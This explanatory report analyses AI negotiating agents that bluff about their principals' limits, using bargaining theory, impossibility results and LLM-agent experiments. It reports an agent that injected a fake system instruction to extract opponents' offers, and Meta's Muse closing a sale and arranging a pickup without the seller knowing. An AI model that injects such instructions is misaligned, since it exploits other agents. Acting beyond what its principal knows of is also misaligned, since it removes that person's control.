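# When both negotiating AI agents bluff: failed deals, delay and lost value

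## Background on hidden limits, bluffs and failed deals

In most negotiations, each side keeps secret the worst price it would accept, and people often misstate that limit to get better terms. AI agents that negotiate for people and firms now face the same choice, and when both sides use agents, both may misstate their limits at once. The two misstatements might offset each other and lead to roughly the same deal as honesty would have. They might also prevent deals that both parties wanted, or delay and distort the deals that are still made.

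Suppose a firm wants to buy a used machine and authorises its AI agent to pay up to 100. The machine's owner authorises another agent to accept 80 or more. Neither agent knows the other's limit. The buyer's agent says it cannot pay more than 85, and the seller's agent says it cannot accept less than 95. If each believed the other, they would break off negotiations, even though any price between 80 and 100 would have left both the firm and the owner better off.

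The firm and the owner are the *principals*, the people or organisations for whom the agents negotiate. Their *limits*, which economists call reservation prices, are the most the buyer would pay (here 100) and the least the seller would accept (here 80). The *surplus* is the value that a deal creates, which for a single sale is the buyer's limit minus the seller's, here 20. The price affects how the principals split the surplus but not its size. At 90 each principal gains 10, and at 97 the firm gains 3 and the owner 17.

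Each limit is *private information*, known to only one side. A *bluff* is a statement or offer meant to make the other side misjudge one's limit, priorities or willingness to wait, so the claims of 85 and 95 are both bluffs. *Shading* means offering less than one's limit as a buyer, or asking more than one's limit as a seller, whether or not anyone says anything false. An *impasse* is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though one would have benefited both sides. If the firm would pay only 70 and the owner needs 80, the agents should part without a sale, and this is not an impasse because neither side loses anything.

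Agents have good reason to hide their limits, because the other side can use them. A seller's agent that knew the buyer's limit was 100 could hold out for 99. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition of over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents whose prompts the participants had written. One agent performed very well by extracting this kind of information. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from the opening one to the best and final. It was not the overall winner, but it did especially well at claiming value for itself. An agent that discloses its limit when the other side does not can therefore expect a worse deal. It is harder to say whether two agents that both disclosed their limits would also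 do worse.

### Lost value and shifted value

Suppose the seller's bluff works and the machine sells at 97 instead of 90. The firm is 7 worse off and the owner is 7 better off, so the bluff shifts surplus from one to the other but leaves the total at 20. Complaints about hard bargaining are often about such shifts, which are easy to mistake for waste.

Value does disappear when the agents reach an impasse, since the machine stays with an owner who values it at 80 while a firm that values it at 100 goes without. The competition produced a vivid case. One participant wrote an agent called "The Art of the Deal" and instructed it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, MIT Sloan reports, and the agent reached so few deals that it struggled to claim value even for itself. (This is evidence about ruthlessness in general. The account does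 not separate false claims about limits from the agent's other tactics.)

A deal can also come too late. If each week of haggling costs the firm and the owner 2 apiece, because the firm rents a replacement and the owner pays for storage, a sale after three weeks creates 8 instead of 20. A count of failed deals misses this loss. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language-model agents bargain over supply contracts, with a buyer that knew the state of demand and a seller that did not. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. Ignoring the cost of time, they secured 95.4% of the first-best surplus, which is the surplus if every worthwhile deal is made on the best terms. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and when each round carried a cost, the loss from delay was 21 to 34% of the first-best surplus. Liang and Xu assumed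 the cost per round and treat it as a stress test, so the percentages indicate what slow agreement could cost but don't measure any firm's actual losses.

Finally, the agents may agree promptly on the wrong terms. Suppose the contract for the machine also sets the delivery and payment dates. Quick delivery is worth 10 to the firm and costs the owner 4. Quick payment is worth 9 to the owner and costs the firm 3. Trading one for the other would make the firm 7 better off and the owner 5 better off, on top of the 20. This is an *integrative trade*, in which each side gives way on the issue it values less. But if each agent pretends that dates are unimportant, for fear of being charged for what its principal wants, they may settle on a price of 90 with slow delivery and slow payment. They would then lose the extra 12, and neither principal would find out. Many important negotiations also combine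 several issues. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) lists labour contracts that fix wages, benefits and working conditions together, as well as patent portfolios and international agreements.

Liang and Xu found that their weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, and they count this as destroying value. But such a contract can shift value from one party to the other without reducing the total. If the firm bought the machine for 110, it would lose 10 and the owner would gain 30, so the total gain would still be 20. The firm would have good reason to stop using the agent, but the sale would not make the economy as a whole poorer.

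### False statements, silence and shaded offers

The buyer's agent can hide its limit of 100 from the seller's agent in several ways. It can falsely state that its limit is 85, decline to discuss its limit, or offer 85 without saying whether it would pay more. The offer is truthful, since the firm would happily buy at 85, but it serves much the same purpose as the lie.

A rule against false statements would stop the agent from claiming a limit of 85, but the agent could still keep quiet about its limit or open at 85. A rule of full disclosure would go much further and require both agents to reveal what their principals would accept. Either rule could be called an *honesty regime*, a rule that binds both agents to honesty, and people who favour "honest agents" do not always say which they mean.

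The difference is large because shading alone can prevent a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, discuss a game in which buyer and seller simultaneously name a price. They trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is higher, and otherwise do not trade. Neither side makes any claim about its limit, so neither can lie. Suppose that limits can fall anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability. In the equilibrium the paper describes, where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's, a buyer with a limit of 100 names a price of 75. Even though each side expects the other to shade, the owner who needs 80 cannot sell to this buyer, and the surplus of 20 is lost. The paper does not work through this sale, but the result follows directly from its formula.

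A bluff about one's own limit also differs from fraud about the goods. If the owner's agent falsely claims that the machine runs, the firm no longer knows what it is buying and may pay for something it would never have wanted. If the agent instead falsely claims a limit of 95, the firm still knows exactly what the machine is worth to it. A textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, makes the same distinction. Problems with "lemons", goods with hidden defects, arise only when the buyer is poorly informed about quality, and publishing the information can ease them. Hidden limits cause problems even when both sides know the goods perfectly. Bluffs about limits have respectable defenders, who regard them as an accepted part of bargaining.

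### Two intuitions about mutual bluffing

Bluffing by both sides may be harmless if each can work out the other's true limit. If sellers always add 15 to their limit, a buyer's agent that hears "I can't take less than 95" can subtract 15 and learn that the limit is 80. The Coase theorem, as the blog Messy Matters summarizes it, holds that people who are free to bargain will reach the efficient outcome, provided that all the information is public. Accurate discounting would in effect make the information public. The right discount might be easier to learn when agents are built on a few widely used models, since the same model exaggerates in much the same way each time.

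The opposite intuition is that discounting sellers' claims can still prevent deals, because some sellers exaggerate more than others. Suppose that half of the sellers who claim a limit of 95 mean it, and the other half would take 80. A buyer's agent with a limit of 100 has one final offer to make. Offering 95 would gain it 5 for certain, while offering 80 would gain it 20 half of the time, or 10 on average, so it offers 80. Its estimate of how often sellers bluff is right, but the truthful sellers still turn the offer down. Each refusal destroys a surplus of 5, and the bluffing sellers lose nothing in this example.

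A fixed discount is also hard to sustain. Once buyers' agents reliably subtract 15, a seller's agent gains by adding 25, and buyers' agents misjudge the seller's limit until they adjust. Messy Matters illustrates the result with a landlord and tenants who haggle over the rent. Sometimes the tenants move out even though both sides would have preferred them to stay at some rent.

On both intuitions, sophisticated bargainers discount each other's claims. The intuitions differ on whether the discount can be right for each claim or only on average. If it is right only on average, some worthwhile deals will fail even when neither agent is ever naive.

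### Agents that already buy and haggle

AI agents already negotiate for consumers and large firms. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases, became available to subscribers paying $20 a month in December 2026, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Users can have Meta's rival agent, Muse, "negotiate on their behalf", for example to sell a car for more, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*. Within weeks of its launch, Muse agreed a price with a Facebook Marketplace buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller realising that someone was coming, as Sood described in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026). Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, MIT Sloan reports, though a human expert at Maersk still approves the final agreement, according to MIT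 CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can establish what is possible under any bargaining rules, which no experiment could do. For example, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when the two sides' private limits come from overlapping ranges, and every value in each range is possible, no procedure will secure every worthwhile deal if either side may refuse it and no outsider subsidises it. Theory also provides benchmarks, such as the 1.25 rounds against which Liang and Xu judged their agents. Its weakness is that it assumes each bargainer works out the best reply to an opponent who is doing the same. People often do not bargain like that, and language models might not either.

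In laboratory experiments, the experimenter assigns the limits, so researchers can check every claim against the truth and distinguish an impasse from a negotiation in which there was nothing to gain. People can do better or worse than the theory of calculating bargainers predicts. In Liang and Xu's reading of this literature, people often come close to the theoretical benchmarks for efficiency, and some experiments find high rates of agreement with little delay even under private information. But participants usually play for modest sums against strangers they will not meet again.

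Real bargaining over houses, wages or lawsuits has stakes that laboratory experiments lack, but researchers studying records of it usually cannot see each party's limit any better than the other party could. When a buyer and a seller fail to agree, researchers cannot tell from the record alone whether a deal could have benefited both. They have to infer the limits from other evidence, so their estimate of the lost value is only as reliable as that inference.

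In experiments with AI agents, researchers can assign the agents' limits and rerun the same negotiation thousands of times, changing a single line of the instructions, but it is hard to know how widely the results apply. When Liang and Xu set copies of the same model against each other under a common prompt, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, so a finding about one company's agents may not hold for another's. Only the buyer has private information in their design, so it cannot show how two hidden limits interact. In most such experiments, nobody owns the goods. In pilot markets like Anthropic's, agents traded employees' real belongings, which gave people a stake in the outcome but made it less certain what each person would have accepted.

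## Theory of bargaining over one price, and whether two exaggerations cancel

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses the simplest game in which both sides can exaggerate. A buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint unless the buyer's price is below the seller's. In that case there is no trade and no second round.

As before, every limit in the range is equally likely, but the range now runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. The buyer's limit, v, and the seller's limit, c, are independent.

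Shading is profitable in this game even though it loses deals. Suppose the buyer's limit is 0.9 and the seller always asks exactly its own limit. A buyer that bids 0.9 trades 90% of the time at an average price of 0.675, so it gains 0.225 per deal and about 0.20 overall. If it bids 0.6 instead, it loses a third of those deals but pays less in each of the rest. It then trades 60% of the time at an average price of 0.45, and its overall gain rises to 0.27.

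To find the equilibrium, suppose that the seller's asks range evenly upwards from some lowest ask, a. If the buyer raises its bid b very slightly, it wins a few more deals, each worth v − b to it. It also pays more, by half of the increase, in every deal it would have made anyway, which are those with asks between a and b. The best bid balances the two effects:

v − b = (b − a)/2, so b = 2v/3 + a/3.

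A seller facing bids spread evenly up to some highest bid, h, reasons the same way and asks 2c/3 + h/3. The lowest ask, a, comes from a seller with a limit of 0, so a = h/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a limit of 1, so h = 2/3 + a/3. These two equations give a = 1/4 and h = 3/4, so in equilibrium the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

(For buyers with limits below 1/4 and sellers with limits above 3/4, these formulas give offers on the wrong side of the limit. Such traders never make a deal in equilibrium, so we can suppose that they simply offer their limits.)

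### What cancels and what adds up

The effects on the price largely cancel. Honest offers would produce a price of (v + c)/2, while the equilibrium price is (v + c)/3 + 1/6. The equilibrium price minus the honest price is (1 − v − c)/6, which averages zero over the completed deals. If the limits are 0.9 and 0.1, the agents offer 0.683 and 0.317 and trade at 0.5, the same price honest agents would reach. If the limits are 0.9 and 0.5, the buyer has more room to exaggerate than the seller, and the price is 0.633 instead of 0.7. Sellers gain as much in other deals. Someone who looked only at the prices of completed deals could reasonably conclude that mutual bluffing was harmless.

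A low bid and a high ask push the price in opposite directions, but both shrink the gap between bid and ask, so their effects on the gap add up. A true gap of v − c becomes 2(v − c)/3 − 1/6, which is negative whenever v − c is less than 1/4, and all of those deals fail.

Half of all pairs have a worthwhile deal to make. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), a survey of the field, reports that 7/32 of all pairs miss one, so 7 in 16 worthwhile deals fail. The average surplus per pair falls by only about 16%, from 1/6 to 9/64, because the deals that fail are the small ones. The average failed deal would have created a surplus of 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the average completed deal.

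"Small" here is relative to the two sides' uncertainty about each other's limits. In the equilibrium, they fail to reach any deal whose surplus is less than a quarter of the range in which those limits might lie. If two firms know only that each other's limits lie within the same range of 40 million, a deal with a surplus of 9 million counts as small.

These deals fail even if each side can discount the other's exaggeration exactly. Each bid in the equilibrium corresponds to a single limit, so once the offers are revealed, a seller that sees a bid of 0.65 can infer that the buyer would have paid up to 0.85. If the seller's own limit is 0.7, it asked 0.717, and both sides can see that they missed a surplus of 0.15. As Ausubel and colleagues note, the rules require the parties to walk away from gains that both know exist. Letting them reopen the negotiation would not be a simple fix, because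 an agent that expects a second chance risks less by shading its first offer.

### One honest agent or two

An agent is honest in this game if it offers its limit, as a rule of full disclosure would require. A ban on false statements alone would have no effect.

The table compares an honest buyer's agent with a bluffing one. The payoffs are averages over every pair of limits under Chatterjee and Samuelson's rules, not figures from a published table. The game is symmetric, so the results for an honest seller are the same with the roles reversed.

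| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Worthwhile deals made | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 100% | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Honest | Bluffs, in best reply to honesty | 67% | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.148 |
| Honest | Bluffs, as in equilibrium | 81% | 0.052 | 0.107 | 0.159 |
| Bluffs, as in equilibrium | Bluffs, as in equilibrium | 56% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

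If the other agent is honest, bluffing raises an agent's average gain from 0.083 to as much as 0.111. If the other agent uses the equilibrium bluff, bluffing yields 0.070, compared with 0.052 for honesty. Each agent therefore does better by bluffing in either case, yet two bluffers get 0.070 each, less than the 0.083 each that two honest agents would get. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the choice that is better for each player individually leaves both worse off when both make it. These gains are averaged over every possible limit a principal might have, and a principal that already knows its own limit may rank the outcomes differently.

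A buyer's agent that is honest while the seller's agent bluffs at the equilibrium level raises the total surplus but leaves its own principal worse off. It completes 81% of the worthwhile deals, compared with 56% when both agents bluff, and the total surplus rises from 0.141 to 0.159. But it also pays more in the deals it would have made anyway. The bluffer's gain rises by 0.037, about twice the increase in the total, so the honest agent's principal loses about 0.019.

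Two bluffs do partly check each other. When one agent bluffs to exploit an honest opponent as fully as it can, 11% of the surplus is lost. When both bluff in equilibrium, the loss rises only to 16%, because each exaggerates less than it would against an honest opponent. A buyer that expects sellers to inflate their asks bids 1/12 more than it would if they were honest, since a very low bid would almost never succeed.

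In this model, mutual bluffing wastes about a sixth of the available surplus. The loss matters, but the agents still capture most of the surplus. The figure depends on the agents playing this equilibrium.

### Worse equilibria

They might not. Leininger, Linhart and Radner, in *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, showed that the same game, with the same uniform limits, has an enormous number of equilibria, ranging from the best attainable to the worthless. The published abstract of *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, one in which offers vary smoothly with the limit and another in which they move in steps.

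An equilibrium in which nobody ever trades is easy to construct. Suppose every buyer offers 0 and every seller asks 1. A buyer could trade only by offering 1, which is at least as much as the good is worth to it, so it has no reason to change its offer. The same logic applies to a seller, which could trade only by asking 0.

Other equilibria depend on a conventional price. If everyone expects to trade at p or not at all, buyers with limits above p offer p, sellers with limits below p ask p, and all the others make offers that are sure to fail. The average surplus is then p(1 − p)/2. At a conventional price of 0.5 it is 0.125, a little below the 0.141 in the linear equilibrium. At 0.9 it is only 0.045, which is 73% less than if both agents were honest, even though each is still making its best reply to the other.

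The uniform case is unusual in that its best equilibrium does as well as any voluntary scheme could. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, studied a broader family of these games, in which the price may fall at any fixed point between the two offers. They proved that for all but exceptional beliefs, the equilibria they studied fall short of the best outcome attainable when limits are private.

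Leininger and colleagues considered the theory's predictions extremely weak and saw no basis in the theory for recommending sealed offers in practice. The linear equilibrium remains a benchmark partly because people seem to play something like it. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, an account of eight experiments, reports that subjects captured a large portion of the gains and that their offers were qualitatively consistent with linear bidding. Theory does not guarantee that AI agents would settle on the same equilibrium.

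### Why better procedures cannot remove the loss

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that when the ranges of possible limits overlap, no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can save all the small deals that sealed offers lose. This includes procedures with more rounds, a conversation or a neutral mediator. Besides the conditions already mentioned, the theorem requires that the two limits be independent, that both sides care only about their average gain in money, and that each side be free to refuse after it learns its own limit.

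The proof uses a result called the revelation principle to cover every procedure, including ones that nobody has invented. For any procedure and any equilibrium of it, we can imagine a mediator who asks each side for its limit in confidence, works out what that side would have done in the equilibrium, and does it on that side's behalf. Neither side has a reason to lie to this mediator, because lying would amount to choosing a different strategy in the original game, and in equilibrium no other strategy does better. So for any procedure, some mediator to whom both sides willingly tell the truth can achieve the same result. The proof then only has to show that no such mediator can arrange every worthwhile deal.

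The obstacle is that buyers and sellers must gain enough from a deal to report their limits truthfully. Suppose a mediator arranged every worthwhile deal, and both sides' limits were uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. A buyer with limit v would trade whenever the seller's limit was below v, which happens with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher limit could claim to have limit v, get the same deals at the same prices, and gain the difference in value each time it traded. To keep that buyer truthful, the mediator must leave it better off than the buyer with limit v by at least that difference times v. Adding up these increments from a limit of 0 gives a buyer with limit v an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

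Sellers can understate their eagerness in the same way, so they must also receive 1/6 on average. The mediator therefore has to pay out 1/3, but the deals create only 1/6 in value. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6, which in this example is as much as the trade is worth.

Economists use the term *second best* for the largest surplus that any voluntary, unsubsidised scheme can secure when limits are private. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for uniformly distributed limits, the best such scheme trades only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game follows the same rule. Cleverer agents therefore could not avoid the 16% loss by negotiating in some other way, as long as each serves its own principal and is free to misstate the limit. The theorem does not apply under a binding rule of full disclosure,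 because agents can no longer misstate their limits and so do not have to be paid to report them truthfully.

A broker who seeks a profit reduces the surplus further. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the most profitable scheme for a broker who controls the only channel between buyer and seller. With uniform limits, this broker allows a deal only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2. The same averaging as before gives a total surplus of 1/12, half of the first best. The broker keeps half of this surplus.

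### When every worthwhile deal can go through

The most important exception is when both sides already know that a deal is worthwhile. Suppose everyone knows that the lowest price each owner of a machine would accept is between 50 and 80, and that the highest price each firm needing one would pay is between 90 and 120. A fixed price of 85 suits every owner and every firm, and it does not depend on what anyone says, so bluffing is pointless and all the deals go through. In the proof, even the firm with the lowest limit and the owner with the highest expect to gain, so a mediator could charge both sides for taking part and cover the cost of keeping them truthful.

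A known gap between the buyer's and seller's ranges makes full efficiency possible but doesn't guarantee it. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, found that when the gap is small, lopsided bargaining power can still prevent deals. Suppose a seller with a limit of 100 can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer whose limit is equally likely to be anything from 150 to 250. A price of 150 guarantees a sale, but the seller expects to earn more by asking 175, even though there is a 25% chance that the buyer will refuse. If the buyer's range started at 200, the seller's best price would be 200 and the buyer would always accept. Loertscher and Marx show that with a large enough gap, bargaining power affects only how the parties share the surplus. They suggest that hospitals and insurers may have such a gap, whereas breakdowns in some retail and media markets better fit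 models in which the ranges overlap.

Several weaker assumptions also let traders escape the theorem:

- **Limits with only a few possible values.** Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose limit is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose limit is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile deal. Any chance, however small, of every value in between brings the impossibility back.
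- **Correlated limits.** If the buyer's limit says something about the seller's, a scheme can use each side's report to set what the other pays, and this can remove most of the reward for lying. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, reviews schemes of this kind.
- **Many traders.** With equal numbers of buyers and sellers and a price that balances supply and demand, Ausubel and colleagues report, the inefficiency shrinks roughly with the square of the number of traders. Ten times as many traders would cut it to about a hundredth.

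The last of these probably matters most for ordinary consumer goods. An agent that can buy a common phone from any of fifty sellers has little room to bluff. Two agents negotiating over a custom supply contract or a single used machine are much closer to the case the theorem covers.

### How bad the second best can get

The 16% loss is specific to uniform limits. For other distributions, the best voluntary scheme, known as the second best, may secure much less of the first best. Earlier work guaranteed only about 32%, while the worst known example still allowed about 74%. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the second best is at least half of the first best for any distributions, provided that the two limits are independent and non-negative and the expected gains are finite. They also constructed cases in which the best scheme secures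 barely more than half, which shows that no higher guarantee is possible.

In those unusual cases, nearly all buyers value the good at close to nothing and nearly all sellers value it close to the maximum, so worthwhile deals are rare. There is also a small chance that the buyer has the highest possible limit, and an equal chance that the seller has the lowest. The best scheme allows trade only when at least one side is at its extreme, so it gives up every deal between less extreme traders. The loss is also sensitive to the exact shape of the distributions. Liu and colleagues describe a closely related family in which the second best comes arbitrarily close to the first best.

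This fits McAfee's earlier observation that private information tends to destroy the largest share of the surplus when there is little surplus available. McAfee also found that if the median buyer's limit is higher than the median seller's, any fixed price between the two medians yields at least half of the first best. In the uniform game, a fixed price of 0.5 yields 75%, compared with 84% in the linear equilibrium. The fixed price gives up some surplus but removes any reason to bluff and any risk that the agents settle on a much worse equilibrium. Someone has to choose the price, however, and both principals have an interest in influencing that choice.

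The one-half guarantee applies only to the best available scheme, so two agents that haggle however they like could still end up in the equilibrium where nobody trades. It is also an average over all possible limits, and some worthwhile deals will fail. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) extended the guarantee to markets with many traders and many goods, as long as each trader values a set of goods at the sum of their separate values.

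## Theory of bargaining over several issues, and misreported priorities

Agents that bargain over several issues at once can waste value even if they always reach a deal, because each may misreport which issues matter most to its principal.

Suppose two firms are winding up a joint venture and have to divide its stocks of two materials, X and Y. Firm A mostly uses X, so it values the whole stock of X at 70 points and the whole stock of Y at 30. Firm B values X at 30 and Y at 70. Half of a stock is worth half as many points, and without a deal both firms get nothing. If they split each stock down the middle, each firm gets 50 points. If they make an integrative trade, in which A takes X and B takes Y, each gets 70, for a total of 140, which is the highest total any division can produce.

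To find that trade, the agents need to know each other's priorities. Suppose each agent reports how its principal would spread 100 points over the two stocks, and a formula then picks the division. The best-known formula is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. In the notation of Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, slightly adapted, it picks the deal that maximises

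(v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂),

where v is what each side gets from the deal and d is what it would get without one. In other words, it maximises the product of the two gains. Doubling A's points would double the product for every possible deal, so the same deal would still win, and nobody has to decide how many of A's points are worth one of B's. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, describe the formula as a compromise between maximising the total, which can neglect one side completely, and doing as much as possible for the worst-off side, which can be very inefficient.

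If both agents are honest, the integrative trade gives a product of 70 × 70 = 4,900. Giving A 1% of Y as well would change this to 70.3 × 69.3, or about 4,872, so the formula leaves all of Y with B. (The example is an illustration. Its figures, here and below, follow from the formula and do not come from a published study.)

### One lie and two lies

A's agent can do better by exaggerating its interest in Y. Suppose it reports 40 for X and 60 for Y, while B's agent is honest. X alone now seems to be worth only 40 to A, so the formula adds a share of Y, which we can call y, to maximise

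(40 + 60y) × 70(1 − y).

The best share is one sixth. Firm A really gets 70 + 5 = 75 points, and firm B gets five sixths of 70, or 58.3. The lie raises A's score by 5 points and lowers B's by 11.7.

*Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) gives an almost identical example. Two buyers have equal budgets, and prices adjust until everything is sold, which in this setting yields the same division as the Nash formula. One buyer values the two goods at 10 and 3, and the other at 3 and 10. If the first buyer falsely reports values of 5 and 15, its payoff rises from 10 to 11 and the other's falls from 10 to 6.67.

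Now suppose that B's agent tells the mirror image of A's lie and reports 60 for X and 40 for Y. The formula gives Y to A and X to B. By their reports, each firm gets 60 points, but really each gets 30. The total is 60 out of a possible 140, and both firms would have been better off splitting each stock in half. They could fix this by swapping, but neither agent can propose a swap without revealing that it lied. (Complete inversion, where A reports 30/70 and B reports 70/30, leads to the same result.)

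| | B honest (30/70) | B lies (60/40) |
|---|---|---|
| **A honest (70/30)** | A 70, B 70 | A 58.3, B 75 |
| **A lies (40/60)** | A 75, B 58.3 | A 30, B 30 |

### Why this game is chicken

In the sealed-offer game over one price, an agent did better by bluffing even when the other agent bluffed, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. Teachers of negotiation often use the same model for bargaining in general, as in Forio's training simulation *The Negotiator's Dilemma*. In the table above, however, A's agent gains by lying only if B's agent is honest, when it gets 75 from lying and 70 from honesty. If B's agent lies, A's agent gets 58.3 from honesty and only 30 from lying. Game theorists call this game *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash.

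This structure holds for any weights, as long as the two principals' priorities are mirror images. The Nash formula guarantees each side at least half of the value it reports for the whole package, a property Gómez traces to earlier work by the economist Joel Sobel. An honest agent therefore gets at least 50 true points, whatever the other agent claims. If both agents invert their priorities, each gets only its less important issue, which is worth less than 50 points.

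The table has two equilibria in which one agent lies and the other is honest, and each agent would rather be the liar. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent chooses at random whether to lie. If B's agent lies with probability p, A's agent expects 70(1 − p) + 58.3p from honesty and 75(1 − p) + 30p from lying. These are equal when 5(1 − p) = 28.3p, so p = 0.15. Each agent lies 15% of the time, and both lie in about one negotiation in 44. The average total is 136.5, which is 2.5% below the maximum.

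The 15% figure depends much more on the size of the lie and the principals' priorities than the chicken structure does. A's agent would do better still by claiming almost exactly B's true weights, say 31 for X and 69 for Y, which earns it 78.3 against an honest opponent. If each agent chooses between honesty and a lie of this size, each lies 28.5% of the time and the average loss rises to about 8%. As the lie approaches the other side's true weights, the frequency of lying approaches the weight of the less important issue, so it would be near 10% for principals who weight the issues 90/10 and near 40% for those who weight them 60/40.

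The results also depend on the formula used to divide the items. Adjusted Winner, which its inventors proposed for divorce settlements among other uses, first gives each item to whichever side reports more points for it. It then transfers fractions of items until both sides have equal reported points. Under that rule, the original 40/60 lie gives A 76.9 and B 53.8, and each agent lies 22.5% of the time.

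The mixed equilibrium also assumes that the agents randomise independently. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions might tend to make the same choice. One would then rarely lie while the other was honest, so any lying would usually produce the worst outcome in the table.

### Equilibria in which the lies cancel

Economists have studied *distortion games*, in which agents may submit any false preferences they like to a bargaining formula. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) analysed the case of a single divisible good. Both sides want more of it, so they have no priorities to misreport, but they can lie about their attitude to risk. The Nash formula gives less to a party that seems more risk-averse. According to the summary in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), each side's best report is the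 least risk-averse one allowed, whatever the other side does, and the result is an equal split.

In Gómez's example, the more risk-averse party would get a third of the goods if both sides reported honestly, but it gets half when both choose their best reports. Misreporting here moves goods from one party to the other without wasting any. But this result depends on a rule that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. When Gómez drops the rule, many splits become possible in equilibrium, an agent that can commit to its claim first has an advantage, and claims that are too greedy can prevent agreement.

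With several goods, agents can also misreport their priorities, and no single report is best against everything the other side might say. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, nevertheless found equilibria with good outcomes. One such outcome is the division that would result if each side got the same budget of play money and bought what it truly preferred, at prices that made demand equal supply. Sobel showed that this division is always an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game for the Nash formula and several others. In the example, X and Y would cost the same, A would buy X, and B would buy Y, which is also the outcome of honest reporting.

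The agents can reach the division in which A takes X and B takes Y by both reporting 50/50. Both reports are false, but their effects cancel exactly. However, the formula can't use identical reports to determine which firm needs which stock, so many divisions tie for best, including the one that gives each firm the wrong stock. In the version of the game that Kıbrıs describes, each agent therefore submits a proposed division along with its report, and the average of the two proposals settles the tie if it is among the tied divisions. Both agents propose that A take X and B take Y, which supplies the information they hid in their reports.

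Other equilibria favour one side. Adsul and colleagues proved that when two parties have values that simply add up, every equilibrium without randomising has both reporting the same weights. All of these equilibria are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other division would be better for both. In the example, the shared report can put anywhere from 30 to 70 points on X. At 30, which is B's true weight, A gets 78.6 and B gets 50. At 70 these payoffs are reversed. The total never falls below 128.6, a loss of about 8%. (Even that loss is a loss only if the points measure something comparable, such as money. Otherwise a point lost by B and a point gained by A have no common scale.)

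Each agent therefore does best when both report its opponent's true priorities. This explains the worst outcome in the table, where A's agent reports B's priorities, B's agent reports A's, and each side gets 30. Each agent is playing its part in the equilibrium that is best for it. Equilibrium analysis rules this out by assuming that the agents have settled on the same equilibrium. Adsul and colleagues also considered a mediator who privately advises each agent on what to report. Such a mediator cannot give both sides more than these equilibria do, but it could stop the agents from aiming at different ones.

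There are reasons not to rely on the efficient equilibria:

- Kıbrıs's results cover equilibria in which agents report simple linear values, like the points here. Sobel found others, and Kıbrıs warns that outcomes after manipulation may not even be Pareto optimal.
- Ties matter a great deal. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, found that under ordinary tie-breaking, that procedure may have no exact equilibrium without randomising. With a more suitable tie-breaking rule, such equilibria always exist, are Pareto optimal, and preserve at least three quarters of the total value from honest reports.
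- A third party can bring waste back. Adsul and colleagues give an equilibrium among three buyers with payoffs of 1.25, 6.75 and 1.25, although another would give them 1.25, 7.5 and 1.25.

Brânzei and colleagues show that, in equilibrium, lying can reduce the geometric mean of the parties' gains by at most half when values add up. They also analyse a different rule, Trading Post, in which each agent spends a fixed budget directly on the goods and receives a share of each in proportion to its spending. In the X and Y example, this rule has an equilibrium in which each agent spends 70% of its budget on the stock its principal needs more, and each principal gets 58 points. If both agents inverted their spending, each principal would still get 42 points instead of 30. The rule reduces the loss from a crash but gives up part of the integrative trade. Brânzei and colleagues also discuss an earlier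 mechanism that makes honesty each agent's best policy, but only by leaving some of the goods unallocated.

### Charging for a false concession

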